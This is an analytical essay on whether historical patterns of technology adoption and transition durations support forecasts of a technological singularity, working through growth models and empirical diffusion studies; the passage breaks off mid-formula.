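# Long-run regularity in technological change and the case for or against a singularity

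## What a singularity would mean, and how regularity is measured

A technological singularity is a predicted time when technology changes so fast that human affairs cannot continue as before and people cannot foresee what comes next. Mathematicians, computer scientists, economists and historians have written about the idea since the 1950s. They disagree over what would cause it, how quickly it would arrive and whether it will arrive at all.

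Some historical records suggest that a new technology takes about as long to replace an old one today as it did a century ago, and some writers cite this as a reason to doubt that a singularity is coming. Other records, such as world population growth and lists of evolutionary and technical milestones, suggest that change has been speeding up for centuries, and some forecasters extend that trend to predict a singularity this century. These records are hard to compare because "singularity" can refer to several claims and "the time a technology takes" to several intervals, so evidence against one claim may not be evidence against another.

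### Four uses of the word

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technological change through *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam's (1958) obituary of his fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the accompanying changes in human life. That progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as people know them could not continue. Ulam gave no date, cause or measure of progress, and he did not record who chose the word.

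In complex analysis, an essential singularity is a point near which a function comes arbitrarily close to any value, which suggests unpredictability more than growth to infinity. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016) instead traces the modern term to black holes, whose event horizons prevent outside observers from seeing in. That may be true for later writers, but it is a less natural reading of "essential singularity", a phrase that two mathematicians would have known from their own field.

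The statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for a singularity in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument depends on what would happen once such a machine exists and doesn't require any historical trend.

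Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, linked the term "singularity" to the cause Good had described. He defined the singularity as the point where existing models of the world fail because technology has produced minds greater than human ones, whether through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. Vinge thought that von Neumann, as Ulam reported him, still had "normal progress" in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it people would just have more technical riches than they could absorb. He treated regularity in the record as evidence for a singularity, basing his expected date of between 2005 and 2030 largely on the "amazingly steady curve" of improvement in computer hardware.

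In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes the singularity as a future period, whereas Vinge describes it as an event. Kurzweil predicts that change in that period will be so rapid and deep "that human life will be irreversibly transformed", and that biological and machine intelligence will merge. His forecast also relies on a steady trend. According to the summary of the book in MIT Libraries' *Year 145* (2011), information technology develops exponentially and at a predictable rate.

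### Acceleration, infinity and self-improvement

Three claims recur in these texts: that technological change accelerates, that it reaches infinity at a definite date, and that machines come to improve themselves. None of them implies the other two.

Growth can accelerate without becoming infinite. Compound interest adds more money to a savings account every year, but never an infinite amount. Machines that redesign themselves need not improve infinitely either, since each round of redesign might take as long as the one before. Machines could also overtake people with no acceleration at all. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* formalises a sketch by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in which human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence rises along a straight line, a + b·t. The machines pass the human level at time (X − a)/b. People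 are poor at distinguishing levels of ability below the human range, so they notice little while the machines are far below them, and then the machines seem to leap. Vinge would call the outcome a singularity, although progress in the model is regular throughout.

Sandberg collected nine meanings of "singularity" and listed proponents of each. He found few people, if any, who thought infinite progress in a finite time was plausible, so the objection that nothing physical becomes infinite applies to very little of what the main writers assert. Sandberg also argues that a growth equation that reaches infinity can still be useful. Newton's theory of gravity contains infinities too, and physicists take them as showing where the theory stops applying. On this view, a model that reaches infinity in some year is a forecast that something in the process will change before then.

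Eden, by contrast, holds that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century include acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. But it is possible to accept some of these without the others. The physicist Eric Chaisson, Eden's own example of a critic, accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but denies that the step would be a break unlike earlier ones.

The distinction matters because historical data provide different evidence for each claim. A series of past events can show directly whether change has been accelerating, but only the exact shape of its curve can indicate whether change would become infinite. Sandberg doubts that such data can support or refute an intelligence explosion, because the process that would drive it may not have begun in the years they cover.

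### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Let x stand for whatever is growing, such as a population, an economy's output or the performance of a machine. In exponential growth, x rises in proportion to its own size:

dx/dt = k·x, which gives x(t) = x0·exp(k·t)

Here x0 is the starting value and k the growth rate. The doubling time is ln(2)/k at every point on the curve, or about 35 years at 2 percent a year. The yearly additions grow without limit, but x is finite on every date. An exponential curve also has the same shape everywhere, because moving along it only multiplies it by a constant. Kurzweil places the present near the "knee" of such a curve, where it turns from nearly flat to nearly vertical, but the position of the knee depends on the scale of the chart.

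In hyperbolic growth the growth rate itself goes up as x goes up. A small number ε, greater than zero, is enough to bring this about:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+ε)

Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating from the start to time t gives

x^(−ε) = x0^(−ε) − ε·k·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes. When it reaches zero, x is infinite, and that happens at

T = 1/(ε·k·x0^ε)

This is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense. With x0 = 1 and a starting growth rate of 2 percent a year, it arrives after 50 years if ε is 1, 500 years if ε is 0.1, and 5,000 years if ε is 0.01. Any positive ε produces a singularity at a finite date, but a modest error in estimating ε moves that date by centuries.

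The same formula implies that each time x doubles, the time left until T shrinks by a factor of 2^ε. With ε = 1, every doubling takes half of the remaining time, so in the 50-year example the doublings take 25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25, and infinitely many occur before year 50. The solution in this case is a true hyperbola, x = C/(T − t), which several researchers have fitted to world population.

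Some growth theorists whom Sandberg quotes rule out a positive ε for knowledge because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. Sandberg replies that this objection requires an abstract model to hold for all time. An equation with a positive ε might describe two centuries well and then fail as other limits begin to matter. The reply is a good one, but anyone who accepts it can no longer read T as the date of any particular event.

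Some curves have a doubling time that keeps shrinking, as a hyperbola does, but stay finite at every date, as an exponential does. Sandberg gives two similar examples from the roboticist Hans Moravec's models, only one of which stays finite. If x starts at 1 and grows at the rate (1 + log x)·x, the result is a double exponential, x = exp(exp(t) − 1), which is finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm changes the result to x = exp(tan t), which becomes infinite at t ≈ 1.57. At t = 1 the double exponential has reached 5.6 and the other curve only 4.7, but at t = 1.5 they have reached about 32 and 1.3 million respectively. An observer with data up to t = 1 would have had little chance of telling which process was under way.

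Kurzweil's equations, as Sandberg sets them out, give growth that stays finite at any finite time. The growth is exponential, or double exponential if the resources for computing also grow exponentially. In a discussion with Vinge and Moravec, Kurzweil tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed so unlikely. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* instead interprets his chart of milestones as a hyperbola with a mathematical singularity.

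A logistic curve starts like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K:

dx/dt = b·x·(1 − x/K)

It is the usual model for diffusion, the spread of a technology among those who could use it. Write p for the share of the ceiling already reached, x/K. The solution has a convenient form in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p): their logarithm rises in a straight line with slope b. At 10 percent of the ceiling the odds are 1 to 9, and at 90 percent they are 9 to 1. Between these points they grow 81-fold, which takes

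ln(81)/b, or about 4.4/b

A technology with b = 0.44 per year goes from 10 to 90 percent of its final use in ten years, and one with b = 0.15 takes about 29. Researchers can use b to compare the spread of a nineteenth-century railway with that of a twentieth-century appliance.

The comparison depends on knowing the ceiling, K. Far below K, a logistic curve is almost indistinguishable from an exponential with growth rate b, so early data give little information about where growth will level off. If an analyst sets K too low, the technology seems to have completed its transition sooner than it did.

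If the stock of useful facts about nature is finite, knowledge may follow a logistic curve. Some writers in Sandberg's list use "singularity" for the midpoint of this curve, where change is fastest and begins to slow.

### Four intervals in the life of a technology

People who report how long technological transitions take may be timing any of these:

- From invention to launch, that is, from a working device or method to a product on sale. Studies of countries often use a related measure, the adoption lag, which runs from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country.
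- From launch to the start of rapid sales growth, the time to takeoff.
- From 10 to 90 percent of final use, the most common form of transition duration.
- From one technology generation to the next, where generations are technologies that serve the same purpose, such as the tape deck and the CD player.

These intervals can change independently. Suppose manufacturers bring out a new kind of music player after 20 years, then after 15, then after 10, and each kind takes 12 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its eventual buyers. Researchers will correctly report acceleration if they measure the time between launches, and a constant if they measure diffusion. After the 10-year gap, the new player goes on sale before the previous one has finished spreading.

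Electricity shows how far the measures diverge for a single technology. Drawing on the physics of energy flow, the anthropologist Robert Aunger divides the history of the universe into 16 transitions, from the first atoms to nuclear power. Aunger (2007), in *A rigorous periodization of ‘big’ history*, dates each transition from the arrival of a new source of energy to the point when mechanisms of control have stabilised the new arrangement. He gives electricity 30 years, with control coming from telegraphs, telephones, railways, professional management and advertising. Yet in a companion paper Aunger (2007) notes that electricity took up to 40 years to become universal in American factories and up to 60 in households. Volta's battery, the first easy source of current in quantity, dates from 1800, and generators did not supply power until the 1860s. Counted from the battery to the last household,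 the transition took most of a century and a half.

Aunger also gives the clearest example of an argument from steady durations to the absence of a singularity. He concludes that transition lengths levelled off about a hundred years ago, perhaps because societies can absorb change only so fast, and that a singularity is therefore implausible. His table separates the duration of each transition from the gap between the end of one and the start of the next. For electricity, the combustion engine and nuclear power, the durations are 30, 30 and 25 years, and the gaps before them are 50, 30 and 20 years. The time societies took to absorb each change therefore hardly changed, while the wait for the next one fell by more than half. Three round numbers cannot establish a trend in either direction, and Aunger himself warns that many of his dates are uncertain. Still, the gaps do not support his conclusion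 that the arrival of major changes has levelled off as well as their absorption.

### When durations add up to a date

Suppose each transition begins when the last one ends. The transitions lead to a finite-time singularity only if infinitely many durations add up to a finite number of years, in which case infinitely much change happens before a definite date.

Transitions of constant duration never produce a singularity, because their total time grows without limit. At 40 years each, ten transitions take 400 years and a thousand take 40,000.

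If instead the first transition takes 40 years and each later one is 20 percent shorter than the one before, the durations are 40, 32, 25.6 and so on, a geometric series whose sum is 40/(1 − 0.8) = 200 years. Ten transitions are over by year 179. The eleventh takes a little more than four years and the thirty-first takes 18 days. At year 195, people would have to rebuild factories and retrain whole professions in about a year, and a day before year 200 they would have about five hours. Aunger's point that the use of new technology is a social process applies strongly here, so the pattern must break by year 200 at the latest.

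A steady shortening is not enough to produce this result. Everything depends on whether the durations shrink by a fixed percentage per transition or per calendar year. Let the duration of a transition that begins in year t be d0·exp(−s·t), so that durations shrink at the rate s per year. The number of transitions per year is then roughly exp(s·t)/d0, and the number completed by year t is about

(exp(s·t) − 1)/(s·d0)

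That is exponential growth. With d0 = 40 years and s = 1 percent a year, about 4 transitions have passed after a century, 16 after two centuries and 370 after five, when each one lasts about three months. Life in such a world might well fit Ulam's description, but the count never becomes infinite.

The table compares four rules, all of which start with a transition of 40 years.

| Rule | First four durations (years) | Tenth transition ends in year | Finite date? |
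|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 400 | No |
| 20 percent shorter per transition | 40, 32, 25.6, 20.5 | 179 | Yes, year 200 |
| 0.5 percent shorter per calendar year | 40, 32.7, 27.8, 24.2 | 227 | No |
| 40 years divided by the transition's number | 40, 20, 13.3, 10 | 117 | No |

The last rule accelerates most sharply at first and completes ten transitions soonest, but the sum of its durations grows without limit. By year 200 it has produced about 83 transitions, while the rule with milder early acceleration has produced infinitely many. The acceleration over the first few transitions is therefore a poor guide to whether infinitely many will occur by a finite date.

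The two middle rules are harder to tell apart in practice. After four transitions and more than a century, the length of the latest transition differs by less than four years between them, and historians seldom agree on the start or end of a technological transition to within four years. The difference shows only when durations are plotted against calendar dates. Under the 20-percent rule, every transition takes a fifth of the time that remains, so the durations fall along a straight line that reaches zero in year 200, while under the calendar-year rule they follow a curve that flattens out and never reaches zero. Because observed acceleration is compatible with both rules, it is not yet evidence of a singularity in the mathematical sense.

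Real technologies, unlike these, overlap, so their durations don't add up to elapsed time. Elapsed time is instead the sum of the gaps between launches. If every technology takes 40 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its use, but launches come 20 years apart, then 16, then 12.8, and so on, all the launches fall within a century, for the same reason that the shrinking transitions fit into two centuries. A constant transition duration rules out a singularity at a finite date only if each technology starts only after the previous one finishes.

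## How quickly households take up new products

The best-known evidence that new technologies spread faster than old ones is a chart of American homes. Each line tracks the share of households that own a particular product, from the telephone onwards, and the lines for recent products are much steeper than those for early ones. W. Michael Cox and Richard Alm, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, published a version in 1997, and the New York Times printed another with their 2008 opinion article. In 2013 Rita McGrath used the chart in the Harvard Business Review to argue that adoption is speeding up for all kinds of products. She pointed out that landline telephones took decades to reach half of all homes, while cellphones took five years or less.

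The investor Jerry Neumann recounts this history in *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024), an essay on his blog, Reaction Wheel. He complains that Cox and Alm gave only vague sources, but he accepts their figures because household data from Our World in Data look much the same. He rejects the conclusion that newer technologies generally spread faster. His main counterexample is the personal computer, which he compares with the two major media technologies before it.

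| Product | From 10 to 25 percent of US homes | From 25 to 75 percent of US homes |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 6 years | 6 years |
| Television | 4 years | 5 years |
| Personal computer | 9 years | 15 years |

The PC took twice as long as radio to go from 10 to 75 percent of households, although it arrived about half a century later. Neumann also reproduces a chart by the economists Boyan Jovanovic and Peter Rousseau of two basic technologies that people adopted almost eight decades apart. He sees no change in the rate of adoption.

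By his figures, none of the three products followed a simple logistic curve. On such a curve, with all homes as the ceiling, the odds of ownership grow at a constant rate. They triple as ownership rises from 10 to 25 percent and grow ninefold as it rises from 25 to 75 percent, so the second rise should take twice as long as the first. It took the same time for radio, a quarter longer for television and two-thirds longer for the PC. The odds grew faster as each product spread, so a single number for a product's speed is an average over a changing rate.

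### Slow at the start of a wave, fast at the end

Neumann takes his explanation from the sociologist Everett Rogers, whose *Diffusion of Innovations* is the standard book on the subject. Rogers lists five properties that affect how fast people adopt a product: its advantage over what they already have, its compatibility with their habits and equipment, its complexity, how easily they can try it, and how easily they can see others benefit from it. Early landlines scored poorly on compatibility because a new subscriber had few people to call, whereas the first cellphones could reach every existing telephone. McGrath's comparison therefore reflects the benefit of joining an established network at least as much as any general change in the speed of adoption.

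Compatibility also improves in a regular way as a family of technologies matures. The first electrical products went on sale before most homes had electricity, and before engineers had settled whether to use direct or alternating current. Each such decision removed an obstacle for later products, so electrical goods spread faster and faster until the 1960s. A new wave began with information technology around 1971, and adoption slowed again. Neumann uses this pattern to explain why the VCR, a late product of the electrical wave, spread quickly in the same years that the PC, an early product of the next wave, spread slowly. People who look back from the end of a wave remember only the acceleration that followed its slow start.

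He warns that a product that spreads quickly is not necessarily important. The electric knife reached a third of American homes in about seven years. The electric blender took about three times as long, but today many more homes have a blender than an electric knife.

The account fits the products Neumann picks, but he gives no independent way to decide which wave a product belongs to, and two waves are weak evidence of a cycle. He also concedes that adoption has slowly sped up over the past two centuries, which he attributes to faster communication and closer social ties. Because messages now arrive instantly, he expects no further gain from faster communication, and so he rejects any argument for a singularity based on adoption speed. His reasoning holds only if communication was the main cause of the speedup, but the formal tests point more to income, which has no such obvious limit.

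### The 10/10 rule

The science writer Steven Johnson sees even less acceleration than Neumann does, at least before the World Wide Web. In *Where Good Ideas Come From*, Johnson (2011) proposes a "10/10 rule" for twentieth-century mass media, under which a new platform takes a decade to build and another decade to find a mass audience. In his main example, television, colour sets took about ten years to become mainstream after the first national colour broadcast in 1954, and high-definition sets took just as long two generations later. He says the rule also fits AM radio, the VCR, the DVD player, cellphones, PCs and satellite navigation.

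Johnson argues that software followed the same pattern. The computer scientist Doug Engelbart demonstrated the ancestor of the graphical user interface in 1968, Xerox sold the first full commercial version in 1981, and such interfaces became the norm with Windows 3.0 in 1990. Johnson finds a similar history for word processors, spreadsheets and email programs.

These cases fit the rule less closely than its name suggests. The graphical interface took 13 years to reach the market, and Sony's VCR took seven from the start of research. The meaning of "mass audience" also varies, from becoming a fixture in American households for radio to overtaking the VCR for the DVD player. Johnson says that the PC took about a decade to reach mass adoption, while on Neumann's figures it took 24 years to get from 10 to 75 percent of homes. Both can be right if a quarter of homes counts as a mass audience.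 Without a fixed threshold, the rule is too loose to show that the pace stayed constant.

Johnson gives YouTube as the exception. Its founders had the idea in early 2005, the site was streaming more than 30 million videos a day within sixteen months of the company's founding, and within two years it was among the ten most visited on the Web. Johnson says the 10/10 rule had become "1/1" and credits the Web for the change. But YouTube was a website for people who already had a computer, a browser and a connection, and the Web was already fifteen years old. Much of the decade for building the platform had passed before YouTube began. Comparing YouTube with high-definition television, which required every viewer to buy a new set, has the same problem as comparing the cellphone with the landline.

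### The Bass model

To test for a trend across dozens of products, researchers need one definition of speed that they can apply to all of them. Many use a model that the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, survey its many descendants. Let F be the share of a product's eventual buyers who have bought it by time t. The model is then

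dF/dt = (1 − F)·(p + q·F)

The factor 1 − F is the share of eventual buyers who have not yet bought. In any year, some of them buy regardless of what others have done, at the rate p, the coefficient of innovation. Others buy because people around them have bought, at a rate that rises with the number of owners. The strength of this effect is q, the coefficient of imitation. If p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic curve with slope q. Yearly sales peak ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch.

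The two parameters affect different parts of the curve. The top row below uses p = 0.024 and q = 0.3, averages that researchers estimated across a dozen markets.

| p | q | Years to reach 10 percent | Years to peak sales | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.024 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.0 |
| 0.0024 | 0.3 | 9.0 | 16.0 | 14.3 |
| 0.024 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 6.6 |

Cutting p to a tenth of its value delays the 10 percent mark by about six years but adds little more than two years to the climb from 10 to 90 percent. Doubling q has almost no effect on the start but nearly halves the time the climb takes. Two researchers can therefore disagree about acceleration simply because one measures the timing of the start of the curve and the other measures the timing of the middle.

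In *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999) studied the time between the development of consumer durables and their launch. The longer this incubation time, the lower Bass's p was and the later sales peaked, perhaps because unfamiliar products take longer both to reach the shops and to win their first buyers.

### Tests on American products

An early formal test, in 1992, did not support the popular view that newer products spread faster. The test covered a large set of home appliances and used several measures of speed, computed from each product's fitted diffusion curve. None of these measures had any statistical relationship to the year the appliance came out.

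Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, found the opposite for 31 electrical household durables in the United States between 1923 and 1996. He fitted logistic curves to all the products at once, estimated their ceilings and slopes together, and dated each product by the year it reached 5 percent of homes. The slope averaged about 0.48 and rose by about 0.09 per decade. A product that reached 5 percent in 1946 took an estimated 13.8 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling, and one that reached 5 percent in 1980 took 6.9. Adoption speed therefore rose by about 2 percent a year.

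Even if such a trend is real and continues, it never brings the duration down to zero. If the slope keeps rising by 0.09 a decade, a product that reaches 5 percent of homes in 2026 will take about four years to go from 10 to 90 percent. If speed instead keeps growing by 2 percent a year, the product will take a little under three years.

Van den Bulte found that household purchasing power, unemployment, demographic change and the kinds of product on sale accounted for almost all the variation in speed, and that no systematic rise over time remained after adjusting for them. On this evidence, households adopted products faster largely because they had more money to spend and because different kinds of product had come onto the market, which would make adoption speed mostly a by-product of economic growth. However, purchasing power rose through most of the 74 years, as did many other things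 that might make people buy sooner, and a regression on 31 products has limited power to separate their effects.

In his data, products that needed large investments in infrastructure, such as radio, television and the cellphone, spread faster than others once they had reached 5 percent of homes. Neumann compared the PC with radio and television, two unusually fast examples, so his comparison is about as selective as McGrath's.

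Van den Bulte also found that the PC spread quickly, which is a bigger problem for Neumann. Their results probably differ because they used different endpoints. Neumann timed the PC's progress towards 75 percent of all homes, while Van den Bulte timed it towards a ceiling that he had to estimate from data ending in 1996. Hartman, Mallick and Talukdar (2012), in *Investigating International New Product Diffusion Speed*, date 20 percent penetration of home computers in the United States to 1989. Neumann found that the PC took 15 years to go from 25 to 75 percent, so it cannot have reached 75 percent much before 2004, and most of its growth was still to come in 1996.

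Underestimating a product's ceiling, the share of homes that will eventually have it, makes its spread look faster than it is. Suppose a product has a ceiling of 80 percent and spreads with a slope of 0.3, so that it takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent of that ceiling. A researcher with a short run of data puts the ceiling at 50 percent. Ten to 90 percent of that lower ceiling is 5 to 45 percent of homes, which takes the product 9.9 years. Recent products usually have the shortest runs of data, so this error can make adoption seem to be accelerating when it is not.

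Both sides of this dispute have cited estimation bias. Van den Bulte has criticized work that found no acceleration for this bias and for invalid inference. Yet in *Wider Gaps in a Flatter World*, Sood and Van den Bulte (2016) grant that bias may also have inflated some of the evidence for acceleration. After reviewing a set of papers that included Van den Bulte's own, they judged that nobody had yet made a compelling case for a broad speed-up.

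### Tests across many countries

Hartman and colleagues extended the question to 31 countries, which together have about 80 percent of world output, and followed CD players, camcorders, home computers and cellphones from 1980 to 2004. They let the slope change as each product spread, whereas Van den Bulte had assumed it was constant. According to Sood and Van den Bulte's summary, there was no uniform acceleration, but speed varied with the number of internet users and with consumer prices. This is a weak test of long-run change, because all four products belong to the same quarter-century, and the data for CD players and camcorders cover only the first seven years in each country.

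Sood and Van den Bulte did find acceleration in a much larger sample of 848 diffusion paths, covering 15 consumer durables in 86 countries between 1977 and 2010. They measured how long a product took to go from 1 percent of a country's households to 10 percent or to 50 percent, so they did not need to estimate ceilings.

They chose 1 percent because launch dates are unreliable even in rich countries. Three earlier studies gave three different years for the American launch of the microwave oven, up to 11 years apart. Some researchers count from the first year with sales data, which often comes well after the launch and makes uptake look faster than it was.

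Products reached 10 and 50 percent of homes sooner as the years went by, and the gain was larger for 50 percent. Fixed levels have their own drawback, because they don't distinguish between buyers acting faster and more people eventually buying the product. Either can bring a product to half of all homes sooner. The two researchers accept this drawback because they care about how soon products reach the whole population.

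As the income gap between rich and poor countries widened, poor countries fell further behind rich ones in the time products took to reach half of households, while the gap in the time to reach the top tenth stayed the same. Rising income went with faster growth for electronics and telecoms, but with unchanged or even slower growth for white goods, such as refrigerators. This may help explain why the early American tests conflict, since the one that found no acceleration covered home appliances, while Van den Bulte's products included radios, televisions, VCRs and PCs.

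### Successive generations of the same product

Comparing how quickly households adopted the radio and the PC mixes the effect of time with differences between the products. To separate the two, marketing researchers have followed successive generations of technology within one market, such as the VCR and the DVD player. One such dataset covers 39 generations in 12 markets. Most are consumer or computing products, including televisions, game consoles and disk drives, but the dataset also includes steelmaking, oil cracking and tyre cord.

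The researchers first measured the wait from launch to takeoff. They dated takeoff to the year when sales growth passed a threshold that depended on how far the product had spread. If it had reached 0.1 percent of the market, sales had to grow by 600 percent in a year, and if it had reached 3.5 percent, by 25 percent. A second method gave the same year for 31 of the 35 generations where both methods applied, and differed by one year for the other four.

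Average time to takeoff fell from 17 years for products launched before 1940 to 3.73 years for those launched between 1940 and 1980, and to 1.55 years for those launched later. It also fell with each product generation, from 7.33 years for the first in a market to 5.58 for the second and 2.86 for the third. Nine of the 12 markets followed this pattern. Time to takeoff stayed the same in two computer markets and showed no consistent trend for rigid disk drives.

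Later generations of a product also launch later, so either the generation or the launch year could explain why takeoff came sooner. When the researchers put both into one model, launch year had a clear effect and generation number did not. This result held when they controlled for the age of the market and the type of technology. The effect of launch year was also almost the same size in markets that began before the First World War, between the wars and after the Second. Takeoff came sooner as the decades passed, but there is no sign that this trend accelerated, as it would before a finite-time singularity.

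People were richer, news travelled faster, and manufacturers had learned to cut prices sooner, all of which could shorten the wait before a product took off. The DVD player fell from about $500 in 1997 to $250 in 1999, while the VCR rose from about $600 in 1972 to $714 in 1976 and took off only when it dropped to $564 a year later. Rival standards may also matter. Tape decks and VCRs had rival standards and took eight and five years to take off, while CD and DVD players had a common standard from the start and took one year each. Van den Bulte found that products with competing standards spread faster than others after reaching 5 percent of homes. Both patterns can hold, because competition between standards can delay the first sales without slowing later ones.

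Newer generations had a shorter wait at the beginning, then spread much as their predecessors had. The researchers estimated how much p and q changed from each generation to the next and found no statistically significant change in any market except steelmaking.

The speed of diffusion can be constant by one measure and increasing by another. Suppose two products each need two years from takeoff to reach 10 percent of their eventual buyers and another 12 to reach 90 percent, but the older one takes off 17 years after launch and the newer one after 1.55. The older product then takes 31 years from launch to reach 90 percent, and the newer one about 15 and a half. Diffusion has doubled in speed when measured from launch, but hasn't changed in half a century or more when measured from 10 percent. Little of this kind of acceleration is left, because the newer product would still need 14 years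 even if it took off at launch.

Takeoff could move so far while p, which governs the start of a Bass curve, stayed the same because the long run of years before takeoff has little weight in a curve fitted to yearly sales. Hardly anyone buys in those years, whereas at a typical p of 0.024, more than 2 percent of eventual buyers buy in the first year.

A conflict with Van den Bulte's result remains, because his interval starts at 10 percent and it halved. This may partly be because he compared different products, and the mix of products changed over the years. Yet incomes also rose between generations, so if income speeds up adoption, p or q should have risen too. It is more likely that the estimates were too imprecise to detect a rise. Few of the 12 markets had more than three generations, so the lack of a significant change is weak evidence that nothing changed.

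*Multigeneration innovation diffusion* (Pae and Lehmann, 2003) did find differences between generations in 45 technologies from 15 industries. People adopted a new generation more slowly the longer it came after the previous one. Imitation was stronger in later generations, but resistance to upgrading, which held back the first purchases, had a larger effect. Van den Bulte has challenged this result too.

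The gaps between launches of successive product generations bear more directly on a finite-time singularity than the speed of diffusion does. In the data on 39 generations, these gaps lengthened in five markets (televisions, game consoles, PCs, rigid disk drives and steelmaking). Two other markets had no clear pattern, and the remaining five had only two generations each, too few to show a trend. None of these markets shows the steady shortening that many managers and researchers take for granted. However, the data cover only existing markets, not how often entirely new kinds of product appear, and the total number of launches can grow even if new generations arrive more slowly in every existing market.

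## How long technologies take to reach industries and countries

When a steelworks adopts a new kind of furnace it usually retires an old one, so industrial technologies spread mostly by substitution. John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric, gave this process its standard model in *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971). They assumed that a new technology that has won a few percent of a market will go on to take all of it. They also assumed that its share grows at a percentage rate proportional to the share the old technology still holds. If f is the new technology's share, then

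df/dt = b·f·(1 − f), which gives ln(f/(1 − f)) = b·(t − t0)

Here t0 is the year in which the two technologies have equal market shares. The curve is logistic, with a ceiling of 100 percent because no technology can take more than the whole market. Sales forecasters have to guess the ceiling, but here it is known, so two early observations are enough to draw the rest of the curve. If a new process goes from 2 to 5 percent of output in four years, b is about 0.24 a year. The model predicts that the process will reach half of output about 12 years later and take 18 to 19 years to go from 10 to 90 percent.

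In Fisher and Pry's 17 examples, that climb took from about nine years, for detergents replacing soap, to nearly sixty, for synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber. The model fits these examples well, but this only weakly supports its assumption that takeovers are complete, because Fisher and Pry chose technologies that were already winning. Even some of those did not take over completely. Natural rubber, for example, still meets nearly half of world demand.

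### Why infrastructure takes decades

In *Time for a Change*, Arnulf Grübler of the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria applied logistic curves to a much wider range of changes. The table gives some of his durations for the United States. For canals, railways and roads, the percentages are of the greatest length each network reached.

| Change | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
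|---|---|
| Cars replace horses | 12 |
| Catalytic converters spread through the car fleet | 12 |
| Steelmakers abandon the crucible process | under 20 |
| Canals | 31 |
| Railways | 55 |
| Surfaced roads | 64 |
| Electric arc furnaces in steelmaking | nearly 70 |

Cars could displace horses quickly because a horse or a car works for only ten to twelve years before its owner has to replace it. Grübler thinks catalytic converters spread at the same speed for the same reason.

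Railways and roads have no such cycle, and they depend on many other systems. The car needed better sheet steel, oil refineries, pipelines, filling stations and mass production as well as roads. American oil pipelines grew in step with the road network, as the telegraph had with the railways. Grübler expects changes that involve more of these connected systems and organisations to take longer. He argues that Americans could replace every car with a zero-emission model within two or three decades, since they will scrap 99 percent of the present fleet in that time anyway. The new energy supply for those cars would take longer to build, which would slow their adoption.

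Transport networks took longer to grow over time, from 31 years for canals to 55 for railways and 64 for roads, but each added more miles a year at its peak than the one before. A logistic network grows fastest at its midpoint, by K·b/4 a year, which comes to about 140 miles for some 4,000 miles of canals. The railway network was roughly ten times as large and took less than twice as long, so at its peak it added more than five times as many miles a year. The road network was about a hundred times as large as the canals and at its peak added nearly fifty times as many miles a year. The durations don't show this acceleration because they are based on percentages of each network's final size.

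Adoption can take decades for reasons other than construction. England introduced postage stamps in 1840, and 37 other states in Europe and the Americas took nearly fifty years to follow. Compulsory schooling took eighty years to spread from the first American state to the last. Slow communication does not explain these delays very well. In 1830, before any telegraph, English farm workers' attacks on threshing machines went from 10 to 90 percent of their final number in 13 days. This counts against Neumann's view that adoption sped up over the past two centuries because communication became faster.

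### Whether Grübler's durations shortened

Grübler assembled 265 American cases, covering both technologies and social changes such as literacy. Durations of 15 to 30 years were the most common, but a tail of processes that lasted two or three centuries raised the average above 40 years. He also calculated the average speed of all the processes under way in each year since 1800. This average fluctuated by a factor of two or more, with peaks around 1840, 1912 and 1970, but tended to rise over the long run.

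Grübler gives two possible reasons for the rise. His sample contains more processes for recent years, which may distort the average. Alternatively, people may now use many more kinds of object, including more that wear out quickly, so that more is changing at once even though no single technology spreads faster than before. He favours constant speeds for single technologies, "other things being equal", but he does not test whether duration varies with launch date, so this is closer to a judgement than a result.

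Grübler also argues that sweeping changes will never happen in weeks or months. His example is the American workforce, which took about two hundred years to move from farms to factories and then to services. He accepts that countries that start later may move faster. Countries that adopted cars late did so faster, but their car ownership levelled off at fewer cars per person.

### When use has no ceiling

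Market shares and adoption rates do not measure how much each adopter uses a technology. A factory with one electric motor counts the same as a factory with a thousand. The economist Diego Comin and several co-authors therefore built CHAT, a dataset that records quantities such as electricity generated or telephones installed, scaled by population or output. It covers more than 150 countries and spans up to two centuries.

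Comin, Bart Hobijn and Emilie Rovito used an early version with 115 technologies to test whether such quantities follow a logistic curve. Comin and Mestieri (2014) describe the result in *Technology Diffusion*. Of 5,678 combinations of a technology and a country, 1,291 had data only for the late, nearly straight part of the curve, and in another 466 a better technology had already pushed the old one into decline. The logistic curve failed in 53 percent of the remaining 3,921 cases. The most common failure, in 1,098 cases, was a ceiling that kept rising. In others, the fitted curve implied that a country adopted a technology before it was invented or more than 150 years afterwards.

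The result limits what a transition duration can measure. The share of homes with electricity stops at 100 percent, but electricity use per person can keep growing for a century after that. If the final level of use keeps changing, the time taken to go from 10 to 90 percent of it is not well defined.

Comin and his co-authors replaced the logistic with a curve that rises steeply and then settles into steady growth. Leaving out corrections for income and wages, it has the form

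ln(use) = a + b·t + c·ln(t − v − D)

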